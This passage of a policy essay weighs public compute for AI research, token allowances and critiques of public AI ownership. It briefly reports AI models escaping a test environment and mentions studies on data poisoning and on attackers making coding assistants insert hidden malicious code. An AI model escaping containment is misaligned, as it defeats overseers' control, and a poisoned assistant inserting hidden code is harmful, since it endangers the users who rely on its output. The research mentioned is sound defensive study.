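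The Pentagon has openly accepted some of this risk, judging in its January 2026 strategy that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) supports the urgency but expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI. A timing error in a Patriot missile battery led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991, even though engineers can trace the rules in ordinary software. They cannot trace a large AI model's behaviour in the same way. A model that behaves well in testing may also not do so in war, where deception and unfamiliar situations are common.

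Closing the gap in government's use of AI therefore depends mostly on technical staff, simpler purchasing, modern data systems and the ability to test models before relying on them. Testing needs some secure compute, and agents that work all day would use many more tokens than a chatbot. An agency can pay for most of those tokens as it uses them, and buy more as its staff learn what works.

Governments could also prepare for having to adopt AI in a rush by arranging for outside AI specialists to join agencies in an emergency, agreeing rules for what the systems may do, and reserving some AI capacity. The specialists would be of little help if the agency had no approved model and every supplier had sold all its capacity.

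## The case for public compute for research and public-good analysis

Safety research is one of many kinds of work that markets underpay for. Employers and unions use a statistical office's inflation figures when they negotiate wages, but none of them pays the office. A court ruling settles one dispute, and thousands of other people can use it to understand their own legal position. A regulator that catches a company making false claims about a medicine protects patients who have never heard of the regulator. Universities do this kind of work too, as do charities such as the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

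Supporters of public compute argue that research and public-good analysis now need AI, and that the people who do this work can't match company budgets. The argument is strongest for research that takes a lot of computing and produces results anyone can use. It is weaker for much of the analysis that courts, regulators and charities do, which needs very little compute.

### Public goods and the compute behind them

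A public good is non-excludable (its producer can't stop anyone from using it) and non-rival (one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else). In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) argue that compute has become an input to many such goods. Their examples include AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MatterGen, which proposes new materials. Universities earn little from discoveries that others can use freely, so they can't outbid companies for chips.

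Both systems came from companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They show that AI is useful in science, but also that companies sometimes supply public goods without a subsidy. The case for public money is stronger where no company has a reason to do the work, as with a study of a crop disease that affects only poor farmers.

Compute itself is not a public good, because a chip that one laboratory is using is unavailable to others. The argument for public compute therefore covers only users whose results other people can use. A start-up that trains a model on free public chips and then sells access to it keeps most of the benefit. Making publication a condition of access is one remedy. EuroHPC, for example, lets companies use its machines free of charge if they commit to publishing their results, according to Nagar and Eaves.

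Many research projects need a large machine for a short time, which is the main reason for a government to provide compute rather than money that researchers could spend on chips, a programmer or better data. A laboratory that needs 1,000 chips for three days a year would leave its own cluster idle 99 per cent of the time, but a hundred such laboratories could share one. Cloud companies also pool demand this way, so this is a reason to share machines, but not necessarily for the state to own them.

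### How far universities have fallen behind

Dean Ball, who counts himself among the techno-optimists and classical liberals, also supports public compute. In Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, he argues that government should build things that help AI development instead of telling developers what to do. When he wrote the article in early 2024, Stanford University had several hundred H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

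That comparison exaggerates the problem, since Meta uses about half of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements. Ball's stronger point is that the leading companies have become less willing to publish and have already tried most of the ideas that academics try. Public money may therefore pay to rediscover some of what they know. But nobody outside a company can check or build on secret results, so repeating the work in public still has value.

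Ball wants public research at least to keep pace on questions such as how models work and how people can control them. He cites an official estimate of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, for a full version of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). That would buy about 12,000 chips a year at the price per chip of xAI's Colossus, if none of the money went on staff or electricity. A programme of that size could study large models closely but could not train rivals to them.

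The Computing Research Association, which represents university computer science departments, wants a similar division of labour. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, written for the association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) say that government should support the organisations and problems that big technology companies can't or won't, rather than compete with industry. They also report that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41 per cent in 2011 to 71 per cent in 2022. Some of them might stay in universities if they had better machines there, though companies would still pay more.

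Free models only partly solve the problem. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, points out that a model with an open licence can be out of reach for people who lack the computers, data and skills to run it. A charity that can't afford its own servers could pay a cloud company by the token to run the model, unless its data were too sensitive to send to the company.

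### Four public programmes

Public compute programmes often try to serve both open research and national industry, and Davies and Vipra see some tension between the two aims. A scheme that has to show it has helped create new companies will choose different users from one that has to show it has led to published research. NAIRR leans towards research, while the European Union's AI Factories give more weight to industry.

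| | US NAIRR | UK AI Research Resource | EU AI Factories | California's CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 5,000 H100-equivalents (2025) | About 5,300 H100-equivalents (2025) | 15 hubs and nine new supercomputers planned by 2026 | No machines yet |
| Owner | Federal agencies, universities and companies | Publicly funded machines at Bristol and Cambridge universities | EuroHPC and host countries | The state, if it is built |
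| Eligible users | Researchers, teachers, non-profits, public agencies, start-ups with federal grants | Universities, companies and public bodies | Researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry | Researchers and start-ups, as proposed |
| Allocation | Monthly review of short proposals | By application, plus a track that AISI allocates | By application | Undecided |
| Results | About 900 teams and educators by mid-2026 | Work on climate, nuclear energy, medicine and AI security | Too early to judge in 2025 | Report due by 1 January 2027 |

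NAIRR began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. On 1 September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $35 million award over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). Two university supercomputing centres, in San Diego and Austin, will run it. The award pays for a national portal, training, user support and coordination. It averages $7 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the annual cost Ball cites for the full programme.

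Federal agencies and companies supply the compute. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, the two largest company contributions with a stated value. Donors sometimes choose the research topic. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

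According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants who send a request by the 15th of the month usually get a decision by the end of the next month. The programme sets no upper limit on the amount requested. Granted's guide for applicants, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), says that the proposal is three pages long, a full project lasts about twelve months and users must make their results public.

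The size of NAIRR is uncertain. Nagar and Eaves put the American resource at 3.77 exaFLOPS, while the British government gives 21 "AI exaFLOPS" for its own. Both totals equal about 5,000 H100s, because Nagar and Eaves's method counts about a fifth as many FLOPS per H100 as the British one. NSF also lists an offer of up to four exaFLOPS from the chip company Cerebras alone, which is more than Nagar and Eaves's total for all of NAIRR.

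The evidence on results is mostly user counts and selected projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that identifies crop pests, trained on 134 million captioned images, and another that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. NSF says that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without the programme. That may be true, but NSF chose the examples and has an interest in the programme. It could learn more by comparing the later work of teams that narrowly won computing time with the work of those that narrowly missed out.

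The UK AI Research Resource began with a £500 million plan for machines at Bristol and Cambridge (Sitaraman and Parek, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, 2025). Ministers cut computing projects after the 2024 election, then promised in 2025 to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Researchers who plan work over five years can't rely on a budget that changes this quickly. The resource's best-documented result is the data-poisoning study run on Isambard-AI.

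The EU launched its AI Factories in late 2024. Each combines access to a supercomputer with help for researchers and companies in fields such as health and manufacturing. The factories draw on EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. That is more than twice as much per year as the estimate for a full NAIRR, though it also pays for ordinary scientific computing. As of August 2025, the EU expected nine new supercomputers to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves doubted that this would be nearly enough to close Europe's gap with the United States. They also asked whether public compute should go to start-ups and industry at all, or only to people who produce public goods.

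California passed a law in 2025 that called for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The cluster needs money from the legislature, but the state left it out of its budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (1 December 2026) reported that an independent group then organised the planning consortium itself, with the state's approval. A non-profit also called CalCompute has asked the public for donations to fund research for the report.

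In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended building CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. The agency would fund the cluster through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay outside bodies for safety checks. The surcharge would make these checks more expensive, which could undermine the goal of more independent testing unless developers are required to buy them.

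California agencies have been able to buy Claude at half price since June. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some of the state's colleges are setting up their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT. Ball argued in 2024 that states were the wrong level of government to provide public compute. He expected them to compete for scarce chips, favour their own researchers and struggle to find staff with experience of large machines. CalCompute is not far enough along to test his predictions.

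### Vanderbilt's four approaches

Ganesh Sitaraman and Karun Parek of Vanderbilt University sort public AI programmes into four approaches based on who builds and runs them. Governments often combine several.

In **outsourced provision**, private companies supply the capacity. This is quick, but it can strengthen companies that already dominate the market and leave government dependent on them. India used this approach to arrange access to more than 18,000 GPUs from ten companies, which keep the machines and offer discounted rates for three years. It turned first to the lowest bidders, which raised concerns that they would supply old chips.

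Under **networked collaboration**, governments fund universities, research institutes and non-profits, which make most of the technical decisions. In New York's Empire AI, for example, researchers at the partner universities guide the design, and the computers are in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Networks are good at training people and at research with no clear route to profit, but they need large budgets for many years to compete with companies for staff.

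China and the United Arab Emirates use what Sitaraman and Parek call **state-corporate fusion**, in which the government owns or steers companies that build AI. The state can direct the whole industry and move quickly, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a decision serves the public or the officials and families who have invested. Few democracies could copy this approach because they lack the control over large companies that it requires.

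A **public option** is a service that government builds and runs alongside private ones. Japan's ABCI computing system, for example, is open to both public researchers and companies. A public option gives users another choice and builds up government expertise, but the government has to keep paying for staff and new equipment.

The categories help show who will control a programme, though their boundaries are blurred. Sitaraman and Parek treat NAIRR as outsourced provision because companies donate so much of it, while Davies and Vipra class it as direct public provision. The new operations centre moves NAIRR towards a network, since university supercomputing centres will now run it. CalCompute would be a public option hosted by a university, if the legislature funds it.

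Sitaraman and Parek favour public options and networks for the expertise they build, and write that outsourcing will "invariably" weaken the state's own capacity. That claim is too strong, because a government with good engineers can learn a lot from managing contracts. A government that buys a supercomputer but leaves the supplier to operate it may learn very little.

Publicly owned computers also still depend on a chip supplier. The designers of Dawn, the Cambridge machine, chose Intel chips partly because Intel's open software can run on other companies' hardware. They worried that Nvidia's software would tie them to Nvidia. But Isambard-AI, which is much larger, uses Nvidia chips.

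### Analysis for the public good

Governments and charities also use AI to analyse information, which usually takes far less compute than developing models. The four tasks below have quite different needs.

Suppose a ministry is evaluating a job-training scheme and wants to know why some people drop out. It has 200,000 sets of case notes, each 1,500 words long. Having Claude Sonnet 5.5 read them all and write 200 tokens about each would cost $1,200 at list prices. Staff who spent five minutes on each set would need almost 17,000 hours, which is about a year's work for ten people.

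The ministry would still have to check a sample by hand. Random errors in 5 per cent of the notes would make the results slightly less accurate, but if the model makes most of its mistakes on notes about people with poor English, the ministry may draw the wrong conclusion about that group. The notes are confidential, so the ministry may need a secure machine even though the work takes little computing. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a separate branch of NAIRR for sensitive data.

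Forecasting rare disasters can take a lot of compute. A flood that happens once in 1,000 years will appear about 100 times in 100,000 simulated years. The margin of error on its estimated frequency is then roughly 1/√100, or 10 per cent, and halving that takes four times as many simulated years. William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 210,000 node-hours on Polaris, a public supercomputer, to simulate weather extremes with machine learning, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). A node-hour is an hour on one server, and each Polaris server has four AI chips, so the award came to 840,000 chip-hours.

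Public compute can help outsiders check companies' claims, since companies have little reason to give computing time to people who might find fault with their products. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's machines to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while their output looked normal. NSF says the team uncovered a new security risk. A regulator or consumer group could commission similar tests of other claims, such as the accuracy of a medical chatbot. Most of these tests would require only tokens and access to the product. Safety institutes do this kind of work for the most dangerous abilities.

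A model uses few tokens to read public comments. In 2025, the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool the UK government had built, to read more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government said the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. That is encouraging, but the government was judging its own tool, and a close match on common themes does not show that the tool would catch one unusual and important objection.

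*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites a study by Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford. Law professors compared AI answers to complex legal questions with answers by other professors, and preferred the AI's 75 per cent of the time. Legal aid charities and courts with many unrepresented litigants could benefit from answers of that quality. But the professors were judging written answers, and a tenant facing eviction also needs to know which facts matter, what to file and when.

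There is little evidence on public-good analysis because few public bodies have published comparisons of the quality or cost of the same work done with and without AI. The costs are clearer than the benefits. Except for large simulations, the uses described here cost so little that a shortage of compute is unlikely to be holding agencies back.

### A token allowance for citizens

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, wants the federal government to guarantee every American some use of AI. He fears a "tokenocracy" in which people and companies with large AI budgets win more lawsuits, run better businesses and have more influence over government. His example is a taqueria owner in Texas whose landlord, insurer and main competitor all use AI against her interests, while her free chatbot limits her to five exchanges.

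Under Frazier's proposal, Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from government-certified AI providers. Each person would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of these providers, on legal help, translation or anything else. Frazier thinks letting people choose their provider would stop the scheme from becoming a subsidy for one company. He prefers this plan to a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give everyone a slice of the company's own future model.

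The money would come from either a charge on the revenue of large frontier model companies or the Universal Service Fund, which uses contributions from telephone companies to subsidise phone and internet access. Frazier does not say how large the allowance should be, though almost everything about the scheme depends on its size.

Suppose an allowance covered one task a day per person like the civil servant's 6,000-word summary, which cost 4.6 cents. It would cost $1.38 a month per person, or $5.6 billion a year for 340 million people. At half price it would cost $2.8 billion, four times a generous estimate of what the federal government now spends on tokens. An allowance worth $20 a month per person at list price, enough for some work by AI agents, would cost about $41 billion a year at half price. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $67 billion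 a year.

A modest charge on the largest AI companies could pay for the smaller allowance, though they would probably pass some of it on to customers. The Universal Service Fund distributes about $8 billion a year, so taking $2.8 billion from it would mean large cuts to the rural internet subsidies that Frazier also thinks are inadequate. The Treasury could reduce the cost by paying only for tokens people used.

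The allowance would also have to be a sum of money rather than a number of tokens, because a token from a large model costs much more than one from a small model. The government could then give people cash instead. An allowance may be better because the Treasury might get lower prices than individuals could, and because some people who would benefit from AI may not try it at their own expense. But a family behind on its rent might reasonably prefer the $20 in cash.

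The case for giving people an allowance of AI tokens rests on fairness more than on public goods, since most would use them for their own benefit. If the main worry is that poor tenants lose in court, giving tokens to legal aid charities and paying lawyers to check the answers would probably be cheaper.

### Whether open access spreads compute too thinly

NAIRR's current users seem to get enough compute to do important work, although a programme that admits almost everyone may give each user too little. If NAIRR's 5,000 H100-equivalents had run nonstop for two and a half years and 900 teams had shared the time equally, each team would have had about 122,000 chip-hours, or 14 chips for a year. That is enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model about eight times. The real average must be lower because other researchers use many of the same machines, but a team could still do serious work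 with half as much.

The objection becomes much stronger if access widens. If 100,000 researchers shared the same machines, each would get about 440 chip-hours a year, or 18 days on a single chip. That is plenty for testing a small model but far too little for training a large one.

Some good research needs very little compute. A team at Cornell University used one of NAIRR's small start-up allocations to build KnotGym, a virtual environment that tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots. The systems did well at simple untying and worse as the knots became more complicated. The team presented the work at a leading AI conference.

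The Department of Energy's INCITE programme instead gives a few teams with larger projects a great deal of time on its supercomputers. Rommie Amaro, a researcher in San Diego, got about 1.2 million node-hours on Oak Ridge's Frontier machine to study a protein on the surface of HIV, enough to use the whole machine for more than five days. Measured by speed at AI work, that equals about 1.9 million H100-hours, or 15 times the average NAIRR share. Amaro's project is a scientific simulation, but a programme could allocate AI compute in the same way.

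A programme can also combine the two. Suppose it has 5,000 chips and gives 10 per cent of each year's chip time to 1,000 small trials and the rest to 100 large projects. Each trial gets one chip for six months, and each large project gets 45 chips for a year. If all 1,100 teams had equal shares, each would get fewer than five chips for the year. Reviewers would also learn from the trials which teams were ready for more.

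NAIRR has moved in this direction. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes small awards that applicants can get within two weeks, as well as "Deep Partnerships", in which companies and other providers work closely with selected projects. According to Granted, one of these partnerships gives teams access to thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips. However, reviewers of large awards may keep choosing famous laboratories, which are the most likely to have compute already.

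OpenMined, a non-profit partner in NAIRR, says in *Two Years In* that listing resources on a portal was not enough and that researchers also needed training and continuing support. Taufer and colleagues warn that a single large purchase of chips could leave universities with many obsolete machines. These points suggest that a smaller cluster with good engineers and a replacement budget would do more for research than a larger one without them.

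Programmes tend to spread money around for political reasons. NSF has about $100 million for state and regional AI hubs and plans around ten awards, with no more than one per state or region. According to Granted, the grants pay for training and coordination, and members have to supply the compute themselves. Hubs may help colleges that have never used a large machine, but a team that needs 1,000 chips for a month will still have to get them from a national programme or a company.

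## The case against public purchase of AI capacity

Critics of public AI programmes expect politics to cause worse problems than spreading chips too thinly. Some think governments will waste the money because they can't hire or build as well as companies do. Others fear that public money will give more power to a few large companies or to the state. Some critics on the left find buying capacity too timid and want the public to own part or all of the AI companies. Much of this criticism is aimed at governments that build their own AI industry, and only some of it applies to an agency that buys tokens.

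### Whether government could build its own AI

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, made the proposal that drew the most detailed criticism. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), they argue that the US government should build and run AI systems alongside private ones. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud data centres, data and models, and the applications people use. Under their plan, the government would build more data centres, train models on them, organise public data and hire many more technical staff. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

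Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who moved from a Department of Energy supercomputing centre to Microsoft, answered the paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Few people who write about public AI have worked in both government and industry, as he has, though he also earns his living in the industry that the paper wants to regulate. He considers the paper's hopes about staff its worst mistake.

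Sitaraman and Pascal expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build public systems and to judge private ones more accurately. Lockwood replies that no such affordable experts exist. He argues that government would have to pay them more than the president earns, and that many would still dislike working in an organization that moves by consensus and rarely removes poor performers. He is probably right about people who can build frontier models, but judging a product takes different skills. To check whether a model reads case notes accurately, an agency needs a few good engineers and statisticians, whom it can hire.

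The paper also blames outsourcing for late, expensive projects and for government's loss of knowledge. Lockwood points out that the most successful public computing programmes, such as Oak Ridge's, already rely on contractors. He says new supercomputers are often late because nobody has built anything like them before, and that moving the work in-house would not change that. This is a good answer to the view that the state must do everything itself. It also supports public compute, since his examples are machines that governments paid for.

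Sitaraman and Pascal promise that public capacity would be "resilient", but Lockwood doubts it. He would like to see one of the ten fastest supercomputers at a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. He also asks what happens to the machines when Congress fails to pass a budget. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 10,000 chips that stood idle for 43 days, the length of the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, would waste about $21 million. However, a laboratory with money already committed can keep its machines running, just as Lockwood's employer kept paying him when he was a contractor during one shutdown.

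Another disputed claim is that a contractor might withhold a critical service because its leaders disagree with the government. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done this, and could not imagine a successful one trying. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since given both sides some support. The company refused to drop its limits on military use, which is close to the risk the paper described, but it did not switch Claude off. The government ended the relationship, as Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*.

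The paper warns that companies with few rivals and little regulation will abuse their power and stop innovating. Lockwood answers that AI companies are in one of the fiercest races private industry has ever seen. He is right about models, but computing power and chip manufacturing are much more concentrated. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Lockwood himself notes that chip designers all depend on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. A public data centre would not change that dependence, because it would need the same chips.

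Sitaraman and Pascal also want government to have its own frontier models for safety research. If a dangerous model appears, they would prefer that public servants encounter it first, in a classified facility. Lockwood calls competing with the largest companies to build such models "not tractable, full stop". No safety institute has anything near the money this would take, which supports his view. He also writes that companies guard their training sites at least as well as governments guard classified ones, and that the industry is not reckless. That is harder to believe since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. But a government laboratory could have had the same accident, so the incident does not show that the public sector would be safer.

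Lockwood's most useful point is that most of the cost of a public AI industry lies in the layers below applications. He is responding to the paper's complaint that companies have spent billions on choosing videos and advertisements, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Helping veterans is an application, so an agency can buy tokens for it without building the layers below. Tokens cost very little for work such as reading case notes.

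Lockwood does not reject every public role, and in his working notes he lists trustworthiness, security and AI for science as areas where government has a particular interest. He also quotes *The Returns of Government R&D*, a study of five large US agencies, which estimates that government-funded research accounts for a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War and concludes that the United States spends far too little on research outside defence. The study is better evidence for public research in general than for public AI, because it covers decades when government paid for a much larger share of the country's research than it does now. Lockwood himself complains that budgets are too unstable, with swings of 8 per cent that drive away staff and partners.

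### Cowen's argument against nationalisation

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it nationalised AI or slowed it down, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). Cowen's article, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, appeared in The Free Press on 15 March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Cowen accepts that top-down control worked for the Manhattan Project, but he points out that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. The best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. He concludes that putting the companies under government purchasing rules would ruin them and let America's competitors take the lead.

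Pay is a serious obstacle. Ten researchers at $20 million a year would cost $200 million, more than twice what IFP wants for the whole of CAISI. China is also strong evidence that a powerful state can still leave model-building to companies. It is much weaker evidence about public money, because China's government steers and supports those companies without running them.

Cowen does not object to government as a customer. The summary of his essay quotes him as favouring "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement". On his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), he writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any administration. But he expects a federal government with no say over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants forms of lasting interference that give officials some control, but not too much.

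If he is right, buying AI could make nationalisation less likely, because a large customer has some influence over the product. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this influence is limited. It was already a customer when it threatened to change Anthropic's terms by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard reads the threat as the start of a longer struggle over how much influence the government has over such companies.

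Other free-market critics distinguish even more plainly between buying AI and building it. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that government "absolutely should use AI tools" but should not develop its own, just as it should not build an operating system. These critics think a contract to buy tokens is roughly what the state should have.

Their remaining objections to buying tokens are modest. An agency still needs people who can tell a good model from a bad one. Lockwood also warns that a company short of staff and machines may not bother with a customer who expects unrealistically low prices. But a mistake is easy to correct, since an agency that dislikes a model can stop paying for it the next month.

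### Public money and private power

Critics on the left worry less about government incompetence than about government helping the largest companies too much. Chen's *The Big AI State*, published in January 2026 by the non-profit research institute Data & Society, makes the fullest version of this argument. Chen rejects the common view that the Trump administration is leaving AI to the market. Federal agencies are offering public land, loans, tax breaks and purchase guarantees to data-centre projects, and promoting American AI abroad. He argues that the public takes on part of the risk while investors keep the rewards.

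Among public compute policies, his argument applies most directly to purchase guarantees. Suppose a government promises to buy $100 million of computing a year from a new data centre for ten years. The promise lets the data centre's owner borrow more cheaply. If demand for AI is strong, the owner sells the rest of its capacity at high prices and keeps the profit. If demand collapses, taxpayers still pay the full $1 billion.

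Chen describes a real deal of this kind with MP Materials, which mines rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for 15 per cent of the company, guaranteed a minimum price of double the market rate for some of its products, and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years.

Ordinary AI purchases are a small part of the support Chen describes. By one estimate he cites, exempting computer equipment from tariffs cost the federal budget $19 billion in 2025, more than six times the average of $2.9 billion a year that agencies have committed to AI contracts. An agency that pays for tokens as it uses them also doesn't guarantee any company future revenue. Chen's objection is therefore much stronger against long commitments and cheap loans than against a department paying a monthly bill.

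Part of Chen's case is also out of date. He wrote that few people were paying for AI, and cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to give investors a reasonable return. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had revenue at a rate of $67 billion a year, about a tenth of that. Investors could still lose a great deal of money, but a lack of paying customers is no longer a good reason to expect them to.

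AI Now Institute, another research group critical of the industry, adds that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. Supporters of public purchase can answer that a careful agency can weaken monopolies by splitting its orders or paying a small company to run an open model. The first federal deals instead favoured companies that can afford to wait for their money, because a start-up with little cash can't offer a whole agency a year of service for $1 or 47 cents. Prices closer to the normal rate would cost taxpayers more but be fairer to smaller sellers.

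### Private models in public services

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026, compares public spending on AI with earlier support for oil, coal and tobacco. The British charity says governments, especially in the United States and increasingly in Britain, act more as AI companies' customers and business partners than as their regulators. British officials describe some of these arrangements as "collaborations" rather than procurement because they plan to develop the tools further.

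The charity is mainly concerned that people can't see how an AI system stores and uses information about them. People who need benefits have only one benefits office, so they can't go elsewhere if they distrust it, as a shopper could with a website. A government that builds its own software may still depend on companies. The British government's Consult tool, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

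Publicly owned machines would keep data from a supplier, but they would not make the system easier for citizens to understand. Privacy International itself counts government-built models among its "black boxes". Published contracts, outside audits and a right to human review of decisions would help them more, and an agency can write all of these into a contract for tokens. Doing so takes bargaining power and some technical knowledge, which small public bodies often lack.

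The comparison with oil suits public spending such as InvestAI, through which the EU hopes to raise €200 billion of investment in AI, but it fits poorly when a council buys transcription software for its own meetings.

### A state that needs fewer people

AI capacity may also give a government too much power over its citizens. To spy on opponents or steal an election, leaders have always needed the help of police officers, clerks and soldiers, some of whom refuse, work slowly or talk to journalists. A government that can give this work to AI needs fewer people to cooperate.

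If an illegal plan needs *N* people, and each independently has a chance *q* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)^*N*. With 1,000 people and a 0.5 per cent chance each, the plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The example overstates how much protection large numbers give, because real people influence each other and many regimes have found thousands of willing helpers. It is still hard to dispute that a plan needing fewer people is less likely to be exposed.

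A government might need little computing to surveil its whole population. Suppose it collected 1,000 written words a day from each of 340 million Americans. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would occupy almost three million officials full-time. Processing them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $900,000 a day at list price, or $330 million a year. That is less than half of what the federal government already spends on tokens, by a generous estimate.

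A limit on public purchases would be a poor safeguard, because a government could do serious harm with the amount it buys now. Control over the model matters more than the amount of capacity purchased. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon could not change those terms on its own. If a government runs an open model on its own machines, no supplier can object, so the worry is greatest for capacity that the state owns.

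Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* argues that the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic threatened to realize an old fear among safety researchers. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Relying on a company to restrain the state is also a problem, because voters did not choose the company. In a March 2026 Hoover Institution discussion, Dean Ball and the economist Russ Roberts considered whether a private company can demand any contractual limits where national security is involved.

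One proposed safeguard is to require government AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious official should. An agency could write this requirement into its contracts and have outsiders test the model before use, for example by asking it to search private messages without a warrant and checking that it declines. This would restore some of the resistance to illegal orders that an agency loses when software replaces staff.

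The rule would work best for flagrant crimes. An official could lie to the model about having a warrant, and a government with its own copy of an open model could retrain it to comply. Some dangerous uses may also be legal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", and a model that followed the law perfectly would have met that demand. Legislators would still have to decide which kinds of surveillance to forbid.

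Supporters of public capacity can also reply that the state is made up of separate institutions. Courts, auditors, legislatures and public defenders could use AI to check the executive, and they usually have smaller budgets than the agencies they watch. Giving them AI capacity would not stop a determined government, but the imbalance would get worse if they had none while the police and the army bought it freely.

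### Owning the companies instead

Some critics think that buying from AI companies leaves those companies with too much power. The security expert Bruce Schneier considers a "public buyer model", in which Washington licenses private language models, and concludes that it would not make the models responsive enough to public needs. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, he accepts that public AI might improve more slowly and be of lower quality, but he thinks wider access to such an important technology would justify these drawbacks.

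In August 2026, Schneier went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, written with the data scientist Nathan Sanders (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may be useful without ever being good investments, because models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months. The best models are also similar, and competitors give away ones that are only a little behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the public to take over what is left.

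Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. Congress would oversee model development in something like a national laboratory, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The models could then be open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed material. A merged public effort would also avoid the cost of several companies training very similar models. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents, though none has produced a leading frontier model.

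The condition about the markets matters because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations and put the federal research portfolio at $200 billion. Two companies at that price would cost $2 trillion, ten times as much as the portfolio. A collapse would make them much cheaper, but they are unlikely to become almost free with Anthropic's revenue at its present level.

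Staff could be an even bigger difficulty. Much of a laboratory's value is know-how that its staff carry in their heads, which the government can't seize. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. They suggest that other private laboratories might not be able to pay much more by then. That seems doubtful for Google and Meta, which could fund high salaries from their advertising profits. Nationalisation would also bring in few machines, because OpenAI owns almost none of the computers it uses. The state would take over its rental contracts and have to keep paying the rent.

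Others on the left argue more from justice than from market failure. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective work, and that any public bailout should bring public ownership. Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* after readers took his earlier column as a call to rescue the companies. He wants the government to seize them without a bailout, and suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". Courts would almost certainly block a seizure on those terms.

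Nationalisation is also the policy most open to the objection that it would make the state too powerful, because it would put the strongest models, their developers and the police under the same government. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent abuse, but that oversight would have to work under every future president.

### Shares and reserved compute

A government can also take a share in AI companies without running them, and this idea has unusually wide support. President Trump was exploring such stakes in June 2026, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). In *AI might be a great investment --- but not for the government*, Schrager (2026) complains that Vice President JD Vance and Senator Bernie Sanders both want a national fund of AI shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to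 American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

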